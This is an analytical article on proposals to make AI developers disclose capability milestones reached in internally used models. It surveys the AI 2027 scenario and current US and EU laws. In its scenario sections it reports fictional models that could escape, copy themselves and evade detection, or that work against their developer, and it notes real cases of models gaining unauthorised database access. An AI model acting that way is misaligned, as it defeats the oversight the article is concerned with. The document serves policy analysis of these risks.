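# Mandatory disclosure of AI capability milestones reached inside companies before public release

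## How models are used inside companies before release

Mandatory disclosure of AI capability milestones is a proposed legal duty for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer would have to report when one of its models reaches a set level of ability, even while nobody outside the company can use the model. The best-known advocates wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research.

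The proposal responds to the fact that developers have their newest models for weeks or months before release. In that time, they test the models and also use them for work.

### From training to release

Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. In post-training, the developer shapes the result into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. During training, engineers save copies of the model, called snapshots, and test them. They may also keep "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards, to find out what the model could do if it never refused. A developer therefore starts to learn about a model's capabilities long before the model is finished.

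Developers judge many of these test results against a safety framework, a published document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. Such thresholds are examples of capability milestones, which are defined levels of ability that a developer finds a model has reached. Outsiders usually learn the results from a system card, a document about a model's tests, abilities and safeguards that the developer normally publishes at release.

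Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, dates several of the stages before release. Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable, so Anthropic added a new step. For 24 hours it kept the first usable version away from the internal tools in which models act on their own, while a small group ran about a dozen quick assessments. Research leadership reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and an early version went into wide internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic continued training the model and adjusted the training several times in response to what staff saw. Some outside pilot users also tried early versions. On 7 April the company announced the model, gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and said it would not make it generally available. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version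 of a newer model, for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity.

Internal use turns up problems that earlier tests miss. Anthropic found that its 24-hour review had not caught the most concerning behaviour that staff later saw in Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks produced failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring, then restored limited access.

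The effects of using a model internally can reach outside the company. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that an unreleased model was among those involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The following month, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) of new urgency in its work on monitoring and containment at all stages of training.

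### What counts as internal deployment

From here on, "internal deployment" means a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the company later releases the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses much the same definition but adds that internal deployment begins when the system is operational and doing work, so a tool that engineers are still building counts as in development.

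If an internal deployment is a model used only inside the company, Mythos Preview stopped being one when it gained outside pilot users, before it was announced and while the general public still knew nothing about it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, avoid this problem by defining the term by what a model does. They count any model that performs "privileged tasks" for the developer, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. A rule based on this definition would cover popular commercial products as well as secret prototypes, which may be right for monitoring but is too broad for a rule about what the public has not yet been told.

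*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may use a model internally and never offer it to anyone else. A disclosure duty that begins at release would never apply to such a model.

### Why outsiders learn late

After a company releases a model, the public learns about it from user complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors' comparisons with their own models. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces none of this information. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose, and regulators cannot reliably find out on their own which systems exist, what they can do or how staff are using them. Internal systems also tend to change continuously, without the numbered versions that customers expect, so there may be no clear date on which a new system arrives.

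Companies sometimes give outside testers access to models before release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. A company could also withdraw silently at any point before giving that approval, so readers could not have known if a fifth company had taken part and left. METR still considered the arrangement an advance on earlier ones because the companies had no veto over the final report.

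### How long the gap lasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that companies usually announce a capability to the public about three to nine months after it first exists. He presented the figure as a guess and gave no data for it. Even people inside the company have difficulty dating when a capability first existed, because a model can have an ability for some time before anybody tests for it.

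In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) used published dates to report that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for "at least six weeks" before its announcement, based on the 42 days from 24 February to 7 April. This number is much firmer than Kokotajlo's, but it describes only one model, and the start and end dates both need some care in interpretation.

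It leaves out the training period, when snapshots already existed and Anthropic already had signs of a large advance. It also leaves out a leak near the end. On 26 March, as Fortune (2026) reported, descriptions of the model turned up in a publicly accessible data store, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a model that represented "a step change" in performance. The public therefore knew that the model existed about 30 days after internal use began, but did not see the test results until the system card came out. Even after the announcement, people outside the partner programme could not try any model from that line until Fable 5 in June, more than three months after internal use began.

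Delaney and colleagues also give figures for two older OpenAI models. GPT-4 spent about six months in internal use and safety testing before its launch. For GPT-5 they cite three weeks, but they explain in a note that this is how long METR had access before release, and OpenAI may have been testing the model for longer. The two figures are therefore not enough to support their inference that the internal period has shortened.

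| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's guess | A capability first exists | Public announcement | About 3–9 months |
| GPT-4 | Internal use and safety testing | Public launch | About 6 months |
| GPT-5 | METR receives access | Public launch | 3 weeks, possibly more |
| Mythos Preview | Wide internal use | Public announcement | 6 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Wide internal use | Leak | About 30 days |

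The dated cases support little more than "weeks or months". Kokotajlo's range is longer than most of them, as expected, since he starts counting earlier, but the public record is too limited to confirm or refute it. The record also includes only models that companies eventually disclosed.

A long gap before release is not in itself evidence of concealment. OpenAI said it spent the six months before GPT-4's release on safety research, risk assessment and revision, and a company that rushed to release its models sooner might well test them less. Advocates of disclosure object that the company keeps what it knows about the model private during that time, even though the model is already in use.

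### Why AI research is the milestone that matters most

A disclosure rule could cover many capabilities, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Most proposals prioritize the automation of AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to design, build and test new AI systems.

If a model can write training code, run experiments and interpret the results, the company can use it to build a successor sooner than its staff could alone. If the successor is also better at research, the next round goes faster again. Researchers call the extreme version of this loop an intelligence explosion. Whether the loop would accelerate, or would run into diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, remains in dispute. A better training method can also improve a model's abilities in biology, hacking or persuasion, even if nobody set out to improve them.

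The second reason is that a model that does AI research can have its effect without being released, by helping the company build its next models. By contrast, a model that helps people make weapons does most of its damage once outsiders have it, though an employee could misuse it earlier. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because choices made inside a company determine which products appear later, and when. They note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude plays an active part in designing the next Claude. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026, which the company says it has done, and a full automated researcher by March 2028.

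Reaching this milestone may also give a company more reason to keep quiet about it. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

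The researchers gave mostly commercial reasons for keeping such a model internal. In 12 interviews they mentioned competitive advantage, since selling the model would give rivals a better research tool. In ten they mentioned the shortage of computing power, since a chip that serves customers cannot run experiments. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Ten interviews also raised reasons to release, because companies need revenue and have to keep investors interested. Some participants thought that leaks and a culture of boasting would reveal milestones anyway.

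These are the views of people who were already interested in the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, many of whom they had found through referrals or through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. Participants at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. The interviews explain why insiders worry but are weak evidence of how common the worry is among AI researchers in general.

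Anthropic's safety framework already includes a formal milestone of this type, a threshold for AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one. The company concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but "with less confidence than for any prior model", partly because many of the objectively scored tests were no longer hard enough to measure the model's abilities and the judgement relied on trends and staff impressions.

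### Milestone reports and other documents

A milestone report is a notice that a model has reached a defined level of ability, whether or not anything has gone wrong or the company plans to release the model. OpenAI published something close to one, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, on 7 August 2026. The company said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. No comparable notice accompanied the start of Mythos Preview's internal use in February.

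An incident report covers an event such as a break-in, a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or an AI system acting outside its limits, and the model involved may have no new abilities. A system card covers a whole model and normally isn't published until release, so it is much longer than a milestone report and generally comes later. A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. A milestone report can be true and complete without such an argument. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish safety cases and keep them up to date so that outside scientists can criticise the reasoning. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers write risk reports on internal use at regular intervals and whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

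There are four broad positions on what should happen when a model reaches a milestone inside a company. Some want developers to tell the public, so that everyone affected can criticize the few insiders who make the decisions. Others want developers to report only to government, which could prepare for the consequences without giving details to rivals or attackers. Supporters of voluntary disclosure would let developers decide what to announce and when, as OpenAI did with Astra. Some critics think a report changes too little on its own and call for stronger measures, such as outside access to internal models or limits on how companies use them.

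## The secret superhuman coder in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's most important models do much of their work before the public knows they exist, and the case for mandatory disclosure draws heavily on this part of the story.

AI 2027 rates each model by how much it speeds up algorithmic progress, meaning the discovery of better training methods. With a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain learns in one week what would take three weeks without AI. Better methods account for only about half of AI progress, and more computing power accounts for the rest, so AI 2027 estimates that a multiplier of 4 roughly doubles the overall pace.

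### Who knows what, month by month

OpenBrain starts using Agent-1 for its own research in late 2025 and releases it in early 2026, after competitors catch up with its older public model. By January 2027 it has Agent-2. The safety team finds that this model might be able to escape from the company, copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing Agent-2, though it also wants the model for research. According to the scenario's notes, further training is still improving the model, so the company sees little reason to launch a product. About 200 employees and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do, as do the Chinese spies inside OpenBrain.

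In February OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the government's AI Safety Institute. OpenBrain's leaders reason that only the executive branch can stop them and that it would be displeased to find out some other way. China then steals Agent-2's weights, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

The superhuman coder, Agent-3, arrives in March. It does the coding work of AI research at least as well as the best human engineer, and it is fast and cheap enough to run in many copies. OpenBrain runs 200,000 of them, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. Research speeds up only fourfold, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of the work become bottlenecks.

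By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, but most politicians, academics and journalists still underestimate the pace of progress. The British government has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but it knows nothing about Agent-3 because OpenBrain defined "deployment" as external deployment.

In July, other American companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) and releasing Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but costs a tenth as much. Outside evaluators get only a week with Agent-3-mini before the launch. In August, China learns about Agent-3's abilities and the plans for Agent-4, shortly before it loses its last spy.

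In September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Safety researchers at OpenBrain gather signs that it is working against the company and write an internal memo. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times, and the public hears about Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up a joint committee with the company to decide whether OpenBrain can keep using the model. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee continues the race and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control.

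| Month in 2027 | Newest internal model | Copies | Multiplier | Best OpenBrain model the public can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 | Not stated | 3 | Agent-1 |
| March | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 4 | Agent-1 |
| June | Agent-3 | 250,000 | 10 | Agent-1 |
| August | Agent-3 | Not stated | 25 | Agent-3-mini |
| September | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 | Agent-3-mini |

The public therefore waits about four months to learn of the superhuman coder. That is an ordinary delay for a real company, and shorter than the six months between GPT-4's first internal use and its launch. But at the scenario's multipliers, OpenBrain makes about two years of normal algorithmic progress in those four months.

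### The argument from secrecy

Kokotajlo gives the reasoning behind the story in the same AI Futures Project essay that contains his guess of a three-to-nine-month gap. It comes down to five premises:

1. A company can build an AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and can use it for months without the public knowing.
2. The company's leaders will want to keep it secret.
3. A small group will therefore judge whether the AI is safe and decide what it may do.
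4. That group is likely to make a catastrophic mistake or to abuse the power the AI gives it.
5. It is wrong for a few people to take such a risk with everyone's future without telling them.

The first four premises are forecasts, although the word "abuse" in the fourth also involves a judgement about which uses of power are legitimate. The fifth is a value judgement. Kokotajlo does not state it in these words, but he calls secret training "unethical" as well as "unsafe" in his title. Someone could accept the fifth premise even if they thought the small group would probably get everything right, or reject it and still want disclosure because of the fourth. The premises support a law only if reports would also lead to better decisions.

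For the second premise, Kokotajlo expects leaders to fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a forced shutdown. He compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid the project from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. He thinks they would still tell the President, because a President who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might close it, while one who already knew would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. So he mainly predicts secrecy from the public, Congress and outside scientists.

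The essay estimates that only "a few dozen people" would be responsible for checking the AI. The notes to *AI 2027* give a similar number. Of the 200 employees who know about Agent-2, 10 work on alignment (making an AI's goals match what its developers intend), 15 on preparing for dangerous capabilities, and 25 on security, monitoring and control. Most of the others work on making the models more capable.

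The fourth premise has two branches. In the first, training goes wrong in a way that makes the AI hide the fault from its developers. Kokotajlo argues that a single such fault could be catastrophic once the AI is more capable than the people checking it and has broad access to their systems. He expects a hurried and largely automated project to produce several. In the second branch, the AI does what its owners want, and they use it to take over the government or to avoid being tried for earlier reckless decisions. His rough probabilities for various kinds of misalignment offer little support, because they add up to 95% and two of the categories are undefined.

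### Would it be abrupt, and would it stay secret?

Secrecy matters more the faster a company is progressing. Six months of secrecy conceals nine months of normal algorithmic progress with a multiplier of 1.5, and five years with a multiplier of 10. Anyone who doubts that AI research will speed up sharply therefore has reason to doubt that secrecy is so dangerous.

Tadepalli is one such doubter. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that faster AI research is evidence only about the automation of AI research. An AI could outperform every human at that work and still lack the data it needs to match experts in other fields, and this data may be slow to collect. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of recent acceleration at Anthropic, in which case AI labour would explain less of it. The futurist Ramez Naam is also sceptical in *Where’s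 the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

The scenario's authors acknowledged in 2025 that AI's progress from research engineer to superhuman at everything could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added to their model the time needed to train a new AI before improved methods take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

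Even if Tadepalli is right, a company could secretly automate its research and gain a large lead over competitors and regulators. His objection weakens the fourth premise more, since the worst outcomes require an AI that can outwit people or overpower governments. The recent record also counts against sceptics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But these forecasts concerned steady improvement in models people could see, so they are weak evidence about a sudden takeoff in private.

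Competition shortens the secret period in AI 2027 but does not remove it. This is a reply to another objection, that commercial pressure will force companies to release their best models early, before competitors take their customers. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 and Agent-3-mini because of this pressure, but it can satisfy the market with a smaller model and keep the larger one for research. Agent-3-mini also needs less computing power, so serving customers takes less away from internal work. Competition shortens the secret period only because OpenBrain's competitors are close behind, and a company with a longer lead could wait longer to release its best model.

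Kokotajlo acknowledges that the first premise could fail if the AI had to learn from millions of customer interactions, since its developer could hardly train it in secret. He expects secret training to be feasible if AGI arrives in the next few years.

So far, companies have been more open than the second premise predicts. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and OpenAI published its warning about Astra, without waiting for a general release. Both announcements mainly concerned hacking, where people defending computer systems need a warning. Anthropic has also published figures on how much of its own research AI now does. Supporters of the premise can reply that companies will have more reason for secrecy as the capability becomes more valuable and more alarming. That may be true, but nobody has yet observed companies becoming more secretive for these reasons.

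### How the authors' dates have moved

The title misled many readers about the forecast. When the scenario came out, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians (the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance) were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In July 2025 the authors revised their model, which pushed its median back by a year and a half.

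Later updates use slightly different milestones. One is the "automated coder", which exists when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was late 2029. By April, it was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to 75%. In its August update, the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70–90%. It counted the scenario's section on China in mid-2026 as a miss, since there was no sign that Beijing had merged its companies' AI projects or heavily prioritised acquiring computing power.

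The forecasts moved sharply earlier on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. This means a company would rather rely on AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. *AI 2027* had put a similar milestone in August 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

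Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR's range for the total acceleration was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. From the estimate, they calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of overall progress by 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%. Their calculations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, depending on the method.

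Others also revised their views after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months, and that many sceptics remain. A forecast that can move this far in three months, largely because of one report about one company, is a poor basis for setting a date in a statute.

The argument from secrecy depends on fast progress while the superhuman coder is kept secret, not on the 2027 date. If the coder arrived in 2032, its owners could have the same reasons to hide it, and a small group might still judge its safety. The date mostly affects how urgently legislators should act, though a long delay could also weaken the third premise if governments and outside testers gained regular access to internal models in the meantime.

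### What a scenario can support

Eli Lifland said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how much detail it contained. They chose what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing and government involvement, then filled in many details they knew were improbable. He recalled giving the specific goals of the AIs in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Such exercises and comments can expose gaps in a plot, but they cannot show how often its events would happen.

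If each of the four forecasts in the argument had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only 41%. Because the possible harm is so large, even a much lower probability could justify an inexpensive reporting duty, but a costly restriction would need stronger evidence. Lifland also said that a story feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That helps draw attention to a risk, but it is also a reason for legislators to examine the premises separately from the plot.

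The scenario can be used to test draft rules. A duty that begins at public release would apply to Agent-1 in early 2026, but it would reveal nothing about the superhuman coder until OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July 2027, four months after Agent-3 is built. It would never cover Agent-2 or the full Agent-3. A duty to brief the White House would change little, because OpenBrain already does so in February. A duty to tell the public when coding is automated would apply in March, when Agent-3 is not yet working against the company and Agent-4 is still six months away.

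## What current law and disclosure bills require for unreleased models

California and the European Union have laws in force that can apply to a model nobody outside the company uses. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The US government had a reporting rule from 2023 until January 2025, and members of Congress have since proposed several disclosure bills. The table compares the main rules, leaving out Illinois, whose law resembles California's.

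| Rule | Does it reach a model used only internally? | What the company reports | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Yes, for large developers | Every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A state agency |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, within New York | A similar quarterly summary | State regulators |
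| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, since August 2025 | Probably, with untested exceptions | A notice that the model passes a computing threshold, a safety framework and serious incidents; a full report only at market launch | The European Commission, which publishes a list of the models |
| US reporting rule, 2023 to January 2025 | Yes, from the planning of a training run | Training plans, security measures and safety test results | The Commerce Department |

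### California's quarterly summaries

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The company chooses the thresholds, and SB 53 does not require it to tell anyone when a model crosses one.

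Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model. "Deploy" means giving a third party access for some purpose other than developing or evaluating the model. OpenBrain interprets the word similarly in *AI 2027*.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. State law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so neither the public nor rival companies can read them.

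The definition of catastrophic risk limits what the summaries have to contain. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Automating AI research is not on the list. If a model did most of a company's research, the company would have to say so only if its assessment connected this to one of the listed harms. Completing its automated research "intern" did not by itself require OpenAI to file a report under SB 53.

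How soon the state receives a summary also depends on when in the quarter internal use begins. Mythos Preview entered wide internal use at Anthropic on 24 February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. A company that files at the end of each calendar quarter would have sent California a summary about a week before the public announcement on 7 April. If internal use had begun on 1 April, the state might not have received one until the end of June. Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders cannot check what Anthropic told the state or when.

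New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on internal use. It also requires large developers to register, and the state has opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Kwon and Casper point out that the state learns from registration which companies it is supervising but not which internal systems they have. They also found that the New York law, unlike California's, had no protections for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of information about a model that a company has left out of its summaries.

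Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. An annual audit might reveal that a model had reached a milestone, but possibly many months later.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act applies when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service, including for its "own use". Kwon and Casper conclude that internal deployment can therefore bring a system under the Act. They consider the main exception narrow because it covers only systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Nobody has yet tested whether it would exempt a model used to help build the next commercial model.

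The Act's rules for general-purpose models are also unclear about internal use. One recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts but does not create duties, exempts a company's own model when it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with "systemic risk", the category meant for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A developer and a regulator could therefore both cite the recital in a dispute over whether an unreleased model is covered.

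Even if the Act applies, the most detailed duties begin only when a company places a model on the market. At that point, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show compliance, requires a Model Report for each systemic-risk model. Kwon and Casper found that the main document for a model that stays inside the company is the company's general safety framework. The duty to report serious incidents, however, applies throughout a model's life. Unlike California's definition, the Code directly names the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories should consider when they look for systemic risks, but it does not require them to send a notice when a model acquires that ability.

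European law requires one notice that can come before a model's release. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission when a model passes that threshold, or earlier if it knows the model will. The Commission then publishes a list of such models. The notice could thus reveal that a company is training a large model, although a company with no plans to offer the model in Europe could argue that it doesn't have to give notice. The notice would give little information about the model's abilities, because frontier models routinely pass the threshold whether or not they can do research.

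### Gaps between one report and the next

Kwon and Casper compared SB 53, the RAISE Act, the European rules and one federal bill as they stood in January 2026. They found that all four could leave internal models without the intended oversight.

Laws in California and New York impose duties when a company decides to use a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. A company could measure extensive use by the number of employees with access, the share of its computing power or the importance of the work. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Twenty researchers running 200,000 copies of a model are a tiny part of the staff but could be using most of the company's chips.

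Both states also leave open which changes to a model require a new report before the next filing. Suppose a company accurately describes a model in its March summary, and further training in April enables the model to do most of the company's coding. The company could wait until June to update the state without clearly breaking a rule. The European rules do require a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but developers decide which changes are material. The lack of a clear trigger is the most serious of the gaps for a duty meant to catch milestones, because a company can reach a milestone between filings.

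Regulators also can do little to check what they receive. California and New York get summaries of risk assessments without the underlying test data, and neither state's law provides for independent verification. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, since oversight depends on information that only oversight could compel companies to provide. They contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. But nuclear and medicines regulators can also refuse permission, so the comparison supports more than a duty to report.

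The analysis covers only legal texts, so it cannot show whether any company has used the gaps to avoid reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a later report for the Carnegie Endowment, looks at California's SB 53 after its first year and describes the law as a way to produce evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The report is mainly a guide for officials who still have to decide basic matters, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It is therefore better evidence of what California has yet to decide than of how well companies have complied.

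During that first year, several previously hypothetical risks were documented. Models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to respond to "recursive self-improvement", by which they mean the full automation of AI research. They list this as future work, in effect conceding that SB 53 does not yet deal with the milestone that advocates of disclosure care about most. One co-author now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the quarterly summaries, and another works for Anthropic, which is subject to the law.

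### From a federal duty to voluntary reviews

For a little over a year, the US government required AI companies to report on certain models whether or not they had released them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological data. They also had to describe how they protected the training process and the model's weights, and to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people try to bring out a model's dangerous behaviour.

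The order listed several subjects for those tests, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself, but not the automation of AI research. Even so, the Commerce Department would have learned about a model like Agent-2 while OpenBrain was still planning to train it, and could have seen the test results before any launch. The reports went only to the government, so the public would have learned nothing from them.

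In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The rule was still unfinished when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can therefore create such a duty without a new statute, at least if the courts accept this use of the 1950 law, but the next president can end it just as quickly.

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order to set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call. This is a large legal change from 2023. An executive order can direct agencies to offer reviews, but it cannot by itself require a private company to take part. A company can decline, or submit one model and keep a stronger one for its own research.

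Critics of this approach include Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that signed a joint letter to Senate leaders that September. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the signatories welcome the companies' voluntary commitments but argue that these let companies decide how much to disclose. They accuse the companies of not being fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and they want binding standards and independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment. They do not specifically ask for milestone reports. A duty to disclose incidents would address their complaint about secrecy, but it would not reveal that a model had automated most of a company's research if no incident occurred.

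One House proposal would put questions about research automation into voluntary testing. The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a draft by Representative George Whitesides dated 20 August, concerns the agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates models before deployment. NIST is the parent agency of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body. Under the draft, NIST could not sign such an agreement unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far AI had done the research behind the model. The answer might include:

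- a measure that the company already keeps in the ordinary course of business
- an estimate of how much of the work AI did without human review
- an explanation of how the company made that estimate

NIST would also have to test whether the new model could do AI research without human help. These questions come much closer to the milestone than anything in SB 53, but they apply only to companies that choose to sign an agreement, and only when a company submits a model for evaluation before deployment. A developer that disliked the questions could refuse to sign, and the government would then lose the test results as well.

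### Disclosure bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, is the most detailed of the disclosure bills. It would bring much of California's system to the federal level. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use. The summaries would again usually be due every three months, and state attorneys general could choose to receive them too. Developers would publish a report on a model only when they deployed it.

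The July text fixes one of the defects that Kwon and Casper found. It drops the undefined word "extensively" and would require a company to explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally at all. But the company could still write its own thresholds, and the definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's. The bill does not require companies to report the automation of AI research.

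The bill would require one report that a new capability could trigger. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside verifier, whose work would cover internal use. The verifier would send the government a supplementary report if new information, "emergent model capabilities" or material changes to a model meant that an earlier finding of adequate safety no longer held. The verifier could send this report between regular filings, even if the developer was unwilling to report.

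However, the verifier would have no reason to write the supplementary report if it thought the existing safeguards were still adequate, even if the model had just automated most of the company's research. The bill requires companies to publish edited versions of the verifier's regular assessments, but not of the supplementary ones. The government could therefore learn within days about a capability that overturned earlier findings, while the public might not learn about it for months.

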